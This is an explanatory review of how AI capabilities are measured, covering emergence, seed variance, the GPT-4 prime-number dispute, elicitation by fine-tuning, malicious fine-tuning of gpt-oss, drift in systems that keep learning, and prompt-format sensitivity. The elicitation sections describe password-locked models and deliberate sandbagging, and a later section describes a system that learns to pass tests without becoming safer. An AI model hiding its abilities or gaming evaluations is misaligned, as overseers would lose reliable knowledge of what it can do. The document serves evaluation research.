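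Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps are a mirage created by the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a score with a threshold can jump even if the underlying probability of a correct answer rises smoothly. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right, and gets each one right independently with probability q. Its chance of a fully correct answer is q¹⁰, so as q rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. A researcher who had measured q could have predicted this improvement. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's group found that only 8% of the tasks with abrupt jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent.

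Some jumps in ability still appear when a continuous metric replaces accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on MMLU with the probability of the correct answer and with a squared error. Both still improved sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Madaan and colleagues trained a single model with 13 billion weights, and its MMLU results jumped after about 800 billion tokens on both accuracy and a continuous metric.

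Zhao and colleagues tested whether the metric had caused their clusters. For addition, they replaced the all-or-nothing score with the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test. The two clusters remained, although this measure has no threshold. For the smaller Qwen2.5 with 10% MMLU data, the loss on MMLU also split into groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). With 5%, the loss formed clusters even though every model's accuracy was close to zero. The training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, much like the harmless in-distribution variation that Jordan found.

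Both sides seem to be partly right. A given model may have or lack an ability, as the emergence view holds, and there is a minimum size for learning it. The sceptics are right that something can change smoothly even when measured ability jumps, but in these experiments it is the chance that a training run produces the ability, which no metric can recover from a single run. These experiments don't show that GPT-3 learned addition by luck. The q¹⁰ argument may be enough to explain that case, and only repeated training runs could settle it.

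### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why identical training can produce an ability in one run and not in another. It uses Pythia, a family of small language models with saved copies from throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

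One test gives a model a sequence that ends in 9, repeats the sequence up to the 8, and checks whether the model's next token is 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. The larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run that the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, so the jump doesn't come from a threshold in the metric.

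To find out what had changed, they compared the copies of the model saved just before and just after a jump. They recorded which earlier tokens each attention head drew on in the later copy, and forced the same pattern on the matching head in the earlier copy. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's performance. In the repetition test, the model needed two of these heads, one that had learned to attend to the previous token and another that had learned to find the token to copy.

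Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one. This would explain why the odds rise gradually with size while each model improves abruptly. They tested the idea on an artificial puzzle in which each output bit depends on a fixed subset of 16 input bits. With eight relevant bits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When they biased its attention towards the right bits, it solved the puzzle in under 1,000 steps.

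The evidence is good for these skills, but they are elementary, and every Pythia model in the study has fewer than a billion weights. Each test also used a single prompt, and the timing of the jump differed between prompts for the same skill. Because the earlier copy was usually from only 1,000 training steps earlier, the experiment shows that attention was the last part the model needed to learn, but other parts may also have been hard to learn.

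### How stable repeated pretraining runs are

The same Pythia models look much more stable on ordinary benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which produced 45 of the 50 training runs, found that average accuracy hardly depended on the seed. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. But the models agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, this score means they gave the same answer to about five questions in eight.

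A benchmark average can be stable across training runs even if the individual abilities behind it vary at random. If a benchmark draws equally on 1,000 separate skills, and each run has a 0.5 probability of producing each skill, independently of the others, then the share of skills acquired has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across runs, compared with 50 points for a test of a single skill.

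Some skills appear at a predictable point in training. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) models the training step at which they form as U = e^α B^β C^γ, where B is the batch size, C is the length of text the model sees at once, and the exponents are constants estimated from the data. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of this step was between roughly 2% and 16%, depending on the configuration.

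Larger models seem to differ less between random seeds, though not in every respect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models first grew similar as they learned how common each token is, then diverged as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest never did. On rare tokens, the models ended up further apart than they had been before training.

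Madaan and colleagues found that most benchmark scores had a standard deviation below one point across their ten seeds at 7 billion weights. This probably understates the variation, because all ten models saw the same data in the same order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar contrast between average scores and specific skills. With three seeds at 3 billion weights, the baseline's average score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5, and training first on an artificial language raised it by almost two points every time. The effect of this extra training on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so one could not tell from a single run whether it helped or hurt.

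Even a point or two of noise can make it hard to compare designs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that changing the starting weights or data order can move benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. That was enough to hide most of the benefit of a new type of layer. In a sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the benefit appeared in every matched comparison of transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. These models were trained on better data, and at least ten times as much of it, so the experiments can't separate the effects of data quality and quantity.

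### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers often train a series of small models to forecast what a large one will do. One model per size is usually adequate for forecasting the loss or an average over many skills, but it is much less reliable for a specific ability. Suppose the chance that a training run produces the ability is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at three successive sizes. If the developer trains one model at each size, the probability that all three lack the ability is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. The developer would then see a score of, say, 5% at every size and might conclude that the next model will lack the ability too, when its chance of having it could be better than even.

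Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the chance of success and the performance of successful runs separately. This takes many runs. If 4 out of 10 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success runs from about 12% to 74%. If the true chance is 10%, a developer needs 29 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success. Doing that many runs is feasible only for small models, but it could be worthwhile for a dangerous ability, because a rare success in a small model would give warning before the typical run succeeds.

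The forecast would still depend on the odds continuing to rise, which they don't always do. In another of Zhao's experiments, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English. The other moves the first auxiliary, and turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences where the two rules produce different questions, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Of the 80 models with six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but it was sometimes the wrong one, so extra size made the result of a single run harder to predict.

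It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had at most 12 layers, and the largest set of repeated runs described here is Madaan's ten models, each trained on only 210 billion tokens. No developer seems to have published repeated pretraining runs at the frontier. A very large model will probably learn elementary skills such as copying a sequence, since all ten Pythia runs learned that one with 160 million weights. The uncertainty should be greatest for abilities that a frontier model is only just large enough to learn, which are often the ones forecasters care about. Testing the finished model avoids this uncertainty, but the result may no longer hold once the developer updates the weights.

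## The GPT-4 update that seemed to lose the ability to recognise prime numbers

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4 had almost lost the ability to recognise prime numbers in three months. The paper, by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of the model that OpenAI offered to programmers. On the same 500 questions, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that had only changed its default answer from "yes" to "no" would have shown the same drop.

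### A test with only one right answer

Chen and colleagues asked the models about one number at a time and told them to reason step by step. When asked whether 17,077 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 set out four steps (check whether the number is even, find its square root, list the primes below that, and try dividing by each) and reached the right answer. The June version answered only "No". Its answers averaged fewer than four characters, compared with 821 in March.

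GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8% over the same period. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the conclusion that the number was prime, and the marking rule counted the "No" as its answer. The researchers suggested that the updates had changed how the models responded to the instruction to reason. A simpler version reached the public. The headline of Confino's report in *Fortune* (2023) was that ChatGPT had gone from answering a simple maths problem correctly 98% of the time to just 2%.

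In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) then tested the same models on 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), which the original test had left out. The numbers came from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and were guessing, and that fine-tuning had determined which answer each model usually guessed.

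They also doubted that the March version had done the reasoning it wrote down. For 19,997, it listed every prime it needed to try, then asserted that none of them divided the number. They admitted that the line between carrying out a procedure and pretending to is unclear, but writing out each remainder would have been much better evidence that the model had done the divisions.

The effect of testing only primes is easy to work out. Let h be the share of primes that a model calls prime, f the share of composites that it calls prime, and q the share of test items that are prime. Its accuracy is then

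qh + (1 − q)(1 − f).

If every item is prime, q is 1, so the term with f disappears and the accuracy equals h. Adding more primes to the test would therefore never show how the model treats composites.

| Model | Score on primes only | Score on half primes, half composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always says "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Is right nine times in ten on both kinds | 90% | 90% |

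Moving from the top row to the second lowers the score by 100 points on the first test and doesn't change it on the second test. On the test of primes, the model that always says "prime" even scores higher than the only model in the table that can tell primes from composites.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test. In the revised paper, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2024, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. The June score is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. But 84% is well above chance, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the March version was guessing too.

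The choice of composites could explain the difference. To rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have no factor that small, and about two thirds of all composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would get all the primes and two thirds of the composites right. It would score about 84% on a balanced test with composites drawn at random from this range. The March version may not have used the last digit, but its score isn't evidence that it did anything more sophisticated. GPT-4 probably did lose something under that prompt after the update, though much less than the ability to recognise primes.

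### Behaviour and ability

Other results in the first version of the paper raise the same question. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent each output directly to an automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's outputs in March and 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the output invalid as a program. The researchers pointed this out but, as Narayanan and Kapoor complained, did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct. GPT-4 also directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, which almost certainly reflects a change in willingness rather than knowledge.

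Narayanan and Kapoor explain such changes by the two stages of training. A model gets its abilities mainly from pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly and mostly affects which abilities the model displays. An update is therefore likely to change behaviour a lot and ability very little.

This is a sensible default, but fine-tuning sometimes does destroy abilities. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) cites extensive evidence of "catastrophic forgetting", where training in one domain makes a network worse at others. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the original experiment provided no good evidence of a lost ability, but showing that GPT-4 had kept all the abilities it had in March would take a further experiment.

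The distinction hardly matters to some users. If a company's software passes GPT-4's output directly to another program, a few unexpected formatting marks break it, even if the model can still write the code. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and point out that OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. The update therefore undermined claims about how the service would respond to a fixed prompt, but it did not show what the model could do with a better prompt.

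Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) name the two kinds of claim in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to exhibit the capability. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. For example, a prompt that tells a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary isn't.

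Fine-tuning can help show whether a model has an ability that prompting failed to reveal. The evaluator trains the model on a few correct answers and checks whether its performance improves more than those examples could explain. Ten examples, half prime and half composite, might teach a model to stop answering "composite" every time, but they could hardly teach it long division. If the model then classified large primes and products of large primes correctly, it must already have had most of the ability. Neither side of the GPT-4 dispute ran this test.

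### When fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability

To find out how well the method works, an evaluator needs models with known but hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

A few good demonstrations were usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. One likely reason is that a worked solution contains far more information than a single letter. Demonstrations from a weaker model left performance well below the ceiling, however many the researchers used. They note that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations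 from an earlier version of Claude.

When no demonstrations are available, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This often worked, but only if the model already succeeded occasionally. One of the methods generated 640 attempts per round for 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. If 1% of attempts succeed, each round contains about six successes. If one in a million succeeds, there is only about a 3% chance of seeing any success in the whole run, so training could have nothing to reinforce even if the model has the ability.

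A password is an artificial way to hide an ability, and it may be easy to undo. In a toy experiment, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through later fine-tuning. An ability hidden for some other reason might be even harder to recover.

Taylor, Black and colleagues found much the same in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), with larger models and more realistic attempts at concealment. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model with a deliberately hidden ability. Training on different tasks did not, and neither did training the models to stop refusing requests. Evaluators therefore seem to need at least one good answer to the task itself, and they may not have one if the model is better at the task than any human expert.

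The same training sometimes also raised the scores of models in which nobody had hidden an ability. So a higher score after fine-tuning does not show that someone hid an ability. It may not even show that the model already had the ability, unless the evaluator can tell how much the training taught it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of this. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, so a certain prediction costs nothing and a fair guess between two options costs one bit. They add up the cost of each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

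EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The difference, called the excess description length, is the amount of generally useful information the model has absorbed from the data.

Suppose two models start by guessing at a yes-or-no task, so their loss is one bit per answer, and after training on 1,000 examples both have a loss of 0.1 bits per answer. The first model makes the whole improvement after ten examples. Its total loss during training is 10 bits on those examples and 99 on the rest. Subtracting the 100 bits that the trained model would lose over all 1,000 examples leaves 9 bits. The second model makes the whole improvement after 500 examples, so its total loss is 500 + 50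 bits, and the same subtraction leaves 450. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model needed so little information that it must have had most of the ability already.

In experiments with this measure, *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Since language models have millions or billions of parameters, an evaluator can't assume that two models with nearly the same parameters will get nearly the same score.

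The measure needs careful interpretation because, as Donoway and colleagues warn, a model's early gains may come only from learning the answer format. That could easily have happened with the models in Madaan's study that did badly on MMLU when they had to choose a letter. The measure also depends on the training method and the order of the examples, so it is better suited to comparisons under fixed conditions than to setting a universal threshold.

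Small amounts of training do not always help. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 reasoning transcripts from another model, DeepSeek R1, restored much of the reasoning performance of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved slightly or got worse. The smaller models may have lacked this reasoning ability, or they may have needed a different kind of training to bring it out. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

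With enough training, fine-tuning can also create abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that whether it does so depends less on what the method is called than on whether the process finds something new. Reinforcement learning elicits an ability when it makes a rare but reachable answer more common. It can create one when combined with search, tools or new information, which can lead a model to strategies it would practically never have produced before. The distinction isn't sharp, because "practically never" depends on how many attempts one counts. For someone worried about misuse, though, the origin of an ability matters less than how easily a user could obtain it.

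### Measuring what a model could become

This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune it and nobody can recall it. So before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested what a capable attacker could turn it into by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

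In terms of the score S(w, p, D, c), they wanted the highest score over all the weights that an attacker could reach from the released weights w with a given budget. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. In one stage of training, they removed the model's refusals. In others, they tried to improve its performance in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with 264 practice challenges.

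Biology scores rose substantially after training, most clearly on a set of long-form questions. The released model had scored zero on these because it refused to answer, but after training it did better than the human expert baseline. As with GPT-4 and prime numbers, the low score reflected the model's behaviour and was weak evidence about its ability. Some of the gain on other biology tests came from real improvement, but the model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

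Training hardly improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model solved nothing on simulated networks without hints. It had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. The researchers extrapolated from repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

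Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. The two models did about equally well on a set of outside biology tests, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not beat o3 on any cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

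This is much better evidence than a test of the released weights alone, which would mostly have measured refusals. But the researchers aimed for the worst case and established only a lower bound on it, because they found just one set of weights that an attacker could reach. They say that larger training sets, better harnesses or further pre-training might have achieved more. They also compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, so they underestimated what those models could become and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

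### When an old score still holds

Developers often have to rely on scores from a slightly different model, because repeating every test after every change would be expensive, particularly if the tests include a large fine-tuning run. Wallace and colleagues, for example, tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. They judged it similar enough to the released version, but noted that its scores were not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

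Comparing the answers of two versions of a model can partly check whether an old score still holds. Identical answers to a question get the same mark, so if the answers differ on a share d of the questions, the scores can't differ by more than d. Chen and colleagues recorded how often the March and June answers matched. On a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4's output was identical for about 90% of the questions, so its accuracy could have changed by at most about 10 percentage points, and it rose by two. On the prime number questions, few answers matched, so a new test would have been needed. The check needs no answer key, so a developer could also run it on a sample of real prompts.

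The check works only for the kinds of prompt in the sample, and it bounds only the change in the average, not the change on each prompt. GPT-4 improved on the puzzles overall, but in June it got at least one wrong that it had solved in March. Matching behaviour also doesn't show that two versions would respond alike to further fine-tuning.

Evaluators also can't restrict the new tests to whatever the developer meant to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In another case, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. Training one ability can also improve another, as when including code in pre-training data improves reasoning in ordinary language. So a developer who updates a model's manner or programming skills may also have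 to check its refusals and dangerous abilities.

This makes it hard to write a rule for when an old test result is no longer valid. A rule based on the amount of further training would have missed the models in which one demonstration unlocked a hidden ability. The distance between the old and new weights is also a poor guide, since reordering a network's units moves the weights without changing any output. Changes in behaviour are more relevant, but someone has to choose the prompts used to measure them.

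### Systems that keep learning after release

So far, each update has produced a new fixed model that evaluators could test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems whose weights change continually as people use them. Its example is an imaginary programming assistant that learns from every suggestion users accept or reject. In tests before release, the assistant refuses to write malicious software. But many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so over thousands of conversations it learns to comply when users object. This happens without an attack, and no single update looks important.

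A simple example shows how this could escape notice. Suppose the assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests, odds of 99 to 1, and each update multiplies those odds by e^(−0.005), a reduction of about half a percent. After 1,000 updates the odds are 99 × e^(−5), or about 0.67 to 1, and the refusal rate is 40%. No single update lowers the rate by more than about an eighth of a percentage point, so a developer who compared each version only with the previous one probably couldn't distinguish the change from noise.

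The Oxford initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would keep a system within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and trigger new tests when it moved too far. In this example, a limit of five points below the original 99% would trigger a test after about 370 updates. When a system learns, the tests also become part of its experience, and it may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. The initiative therefore hopes that researchers will learn to monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals directly, but it says the tools for this don't exist yet.

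It also argues that the EU AI Act, the UK's approach and US executive orders all assume that developing a system and deploying it are separate stages. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer could meet a requirement to test before release and be offering a substantially different system a few months later. Regulators would need to attach an expiry date or a re-testing condition to each test result, and auditors would need continuing access to the system.

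Pacchiardi and colleagues define the problem more broadly. A system can learn within a single conversation, by storing information that it uses in later ones, or by changing its weights. The Oxford initiative excludes memory and document retrieval because they don't change the weights and because a developer can delete a harmful document far more easily than a harmful pattern in the weights. That is a good reason to worry more about weight changes, but a score also depends on the run conditions, and a system with six months of stored notes runs under different conditions from the one evaluators tested, which had no notes.

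Pacchiardi and colleagues model a system that changes with use as having an internal state z, which includes its memory and weights. They write the probabilities of its outputs for an input x as p(· | z, x). The state changes after every exchange, so copies of one released system diverge as they meet different users. Testing every possible history is infeasible, because even with ten kinds of conversation there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 conversations. They propose running copies through many simulated histories before release to estimate how often they end up in a bad state, and then monitoring real copies to forecast how each one's state will change.

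The simulations seem more promising than the forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves warn of obstacles like those in dynamical systems, where small differences can grow until prediction fails. Jordan's image classifiers were somewhat like this, getting different images wrong but nearly the same number. If learning systems are similar, a developer might be able to estimate what share of copies will go wrong, but not which ones.

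The Oxford initiative wrote in January 2026 that frontier models did not yet learn through continual weight changes at scale, and probably would not for some time. But memory that lasts between conversations is already widely used, so two customers who ask the same service the same question may get answers from systems in different states, neither of which the evaluators tested.

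## Prompt formats that change a model's score

Even a model with fixed weights and no memory can give very different results when an evaluator changes the layout of the questions. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested this with formats that mean the same thing to a human reader. One of their tasks gives the model a short passage and asks whether it concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Here are two ways of laying it out, where {text} stands for the passage:

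- `passage:{text}` and, on the next line, `answer:`
- `passage {text}` and, on the next line, `answer`

Accuracy was 4.3% with the first format and 82.6% with the second, which only replaces the colons with spaces. Sclar and colleagues give other examples from other tasks, picked because the effects were large:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| `Passage::{text}` to `Passage:: {text}` | 7.6% | 63.8% |
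| `Sentence[I]-` to `Sentence[A]-` | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| `COMMENT:` to `comment:` | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| `Passage :` to `PASSAGE :` | 37.2% | 44.1% |

Removing capitals helped on one task and adding them helped on another, so there is no general rule about which layout is better.

A score of 4.3% is far below the 25% that guessing would give. The researchers marked these answers by probability ranking, which counts the allowed answer that the model gives the highest probability as its choice. So the model must have preferred a wrong label almost every time. It could have done this by repeatedly choosing a label that is seldom right, much as GPT-4 called nearly every number composite after its June update. In the terms of Greenblatt and colleagues, the model possesses the ability to sort these passages but does not exhibit it with the first format.

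Layout can change a model's score because colons, spaces and capitals become tokens like any others, and the probability of each answer depends on all the tokens in the prompt. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal state of LLaMA-2-7B, one of Meta's open-weight models, just before it answered. On every task they tried, the classifier identified which of ten formats the prompt used with at least 98% accuracy. The model's internal state therefore still reflects the layout when it picks an answer, although this need not change the answer.

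### How large the effect is

The main experiment used 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. Only the format of each prompt varied, while the instructions and worked examples stayed the same. The spread, which is the difference between the best and worst scores, reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, the version with 13 billion weights. This well-known figure is an extreme. With ten random formats per task, the median spread across all the models and settings was 7.5 points.

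The researchers searched 320 prompt formats for GPT-3.5. Across tasks, the median spread in scores was 6.4 points and the mean was 11.0. The spread was at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks and reached 56.2 on one.

Larger models were not always more stable. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 87.6. These numbers aren't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's, because the researchers could not see all of GPT-3.5's probabilities and had to check whether its output began with the expected answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment that reworded prompts for the chat versions of LLaMA-2. The standard deviation across prompts was 13.3 points for the 7B model and 15.6 for the 70B model, even though the larger one did better on average.

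The spread in scores also depends on how many formats the evaluator tries, since each new format can widen the range but not narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least five points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. A small spread over three formats is therefore weak evidence that a model's score is stable across formats.

### How FormatSpread searches for the best and worst format

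Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model calls. Sclar and colleagues' algorithm, FormatSpread, estimates the spread with far fewer by treating each format like a slot machine with an unknown payout rate:

1. A set of rules generates equivalent formats from the original one. It varies the separators, the spacing, the capitals and the style of the option labels, using values that people commonly choose, but never the words themselves.
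2. The algorithm takes a random sample of these formats and gives each one a probability distribution for its accuracy, which is wide at first.
3. It draws a random number from every distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, and tests it on 20 questions that it has not yet tried with that format.
4. It updates that format's distribution and repeats the draw. Starting from no information, a format with 15 right answers out of 20 gets a distribution centred near 73%, and one with 5 out of 20 gets one centred near 27%. The second will hardly ever produce the highest draw again, so the algorithm spends its calls on the promising formats.
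5. After half the budget, it switches to picking the lowest draw, in order to find the worst format. It keeps everything it learned in the first half.
6. The difference between the best and the worst format is the estimated spread.

With 51,200 calls, the search estimated the spread in scores across formats to within one point of the true value on average. Dividing the same number of calls equally among the formats came within four points. For GPT-3.5, the search cost less than $10 per task.

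A simpler method would be to change one part of a format at a time and keep the changes that help. That works only if similar formats have similar scores. To test this, the researchers built chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and counted how often the middle format's accuracy fell strictly between the other two. This happened in 32.4% of the multiple-choice chains and 33.6% of the rest, close to the 33.3% expected from a random order. Some of this disorder could be noise, because each accuracy came from only 250 questions. But the results suggest that an evaluator can't use the scores of two formats to estimate the score of one that lies between them. This is an example of the gap in behaviour that non-convexity loosely describes.

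### Rankings that depend on the format

Suppose that an evaluator tests two models on the same questions in five formats and gets these scores:

| Format | Model A | Model B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 66 | A by 4 |
| 2 | 62 | 64 | B by 2 |
| 3 | 55 | 63 | B by 8 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | A by 3 |
| 5 | 60 | 62 | B by 2 |
| Mean | 63 | 64 | B by 1 |
| Worst | 55 | 62 | B by 7 |

An evaluator who had used only the first format would have reported that A was four points better. Which model is better depends on the claim. A company that can pick one format and keep it might prefer A, whose best score is four points higher than B's. If customers write their own prompts, the mean and the worst score matter more, and B is higher on both. B's lead on the mean is uncertain, though, because the five differences vary so much that their average has a standard error of about two points. Five other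 formats could easily reverse the lead.

In this example, the two models largely agree about which formats are good (the correlation is 0.86), and the ranking changes only because A reacts more strongly to the format. Sclar and colleagues found that the scores of formats correlate only weakly between real models, so a fixed format doesn't disadvantage all models equally. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across formats and the correlation is r, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5√(2(1 − r)) points. With perfect correlation this is zero, and the format doesn't affect the comparison. With a correlation of 0.2 it is 6.3 points, which is more than the 5-point standard deviation of either score.

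In their data, when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Testing more questions would have made the result for one format more precise, but it would not have shown how the models compare in other formats.

The most direct remedy is to use several prompts per task, which Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues called for in *State of What Art?* (2024). According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, they evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that paraphrasing an instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

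Several prompts cost several times as much, unless the evaluator tests each prompt on only some of the questions. PromptEval, a method by Polo and colleagues (2024), uses such partial results to estimate the whole distribution of scores over a large set of prompts. A simple model shows why this can work. Give each prompt i an ease aᵢ and each question j a difficulty bⱼ, and let the chance of a right answer be

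1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢ − bⱼ)).

With 100 prompts and 1,000 questions, there are 100,000 possible tests but only 1,100 unknown numbers, one for each prompt and one for each question. An evaluator can estimate these from a small share of the tests, predict the remaining results, and calculate the median score or the score that 95 out of 100 prompts exceed. FormatSpread finds only the highest and lowest scores, which are a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get. This simple model assumes that a good prompt is good for every question. If a prompt helps with some questions and hurts with others, the predictions for individual questions will be wrong.

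### How much of the effect comes from the marking

These findings assume that the evaluator marks answers correctly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that evaluators often don't, and that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid marking. If a new prompt leads a model to give the right answer in different words, a program that looks for one exact string will mark it wrong. Probability ranking can also mislead, because the option with the highest probability may not be the one the model would have written.

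They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both in the usual way and with a second language model as judge. Given the question and the correct answer, the judge decided whether the model's response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability ranking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.) Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

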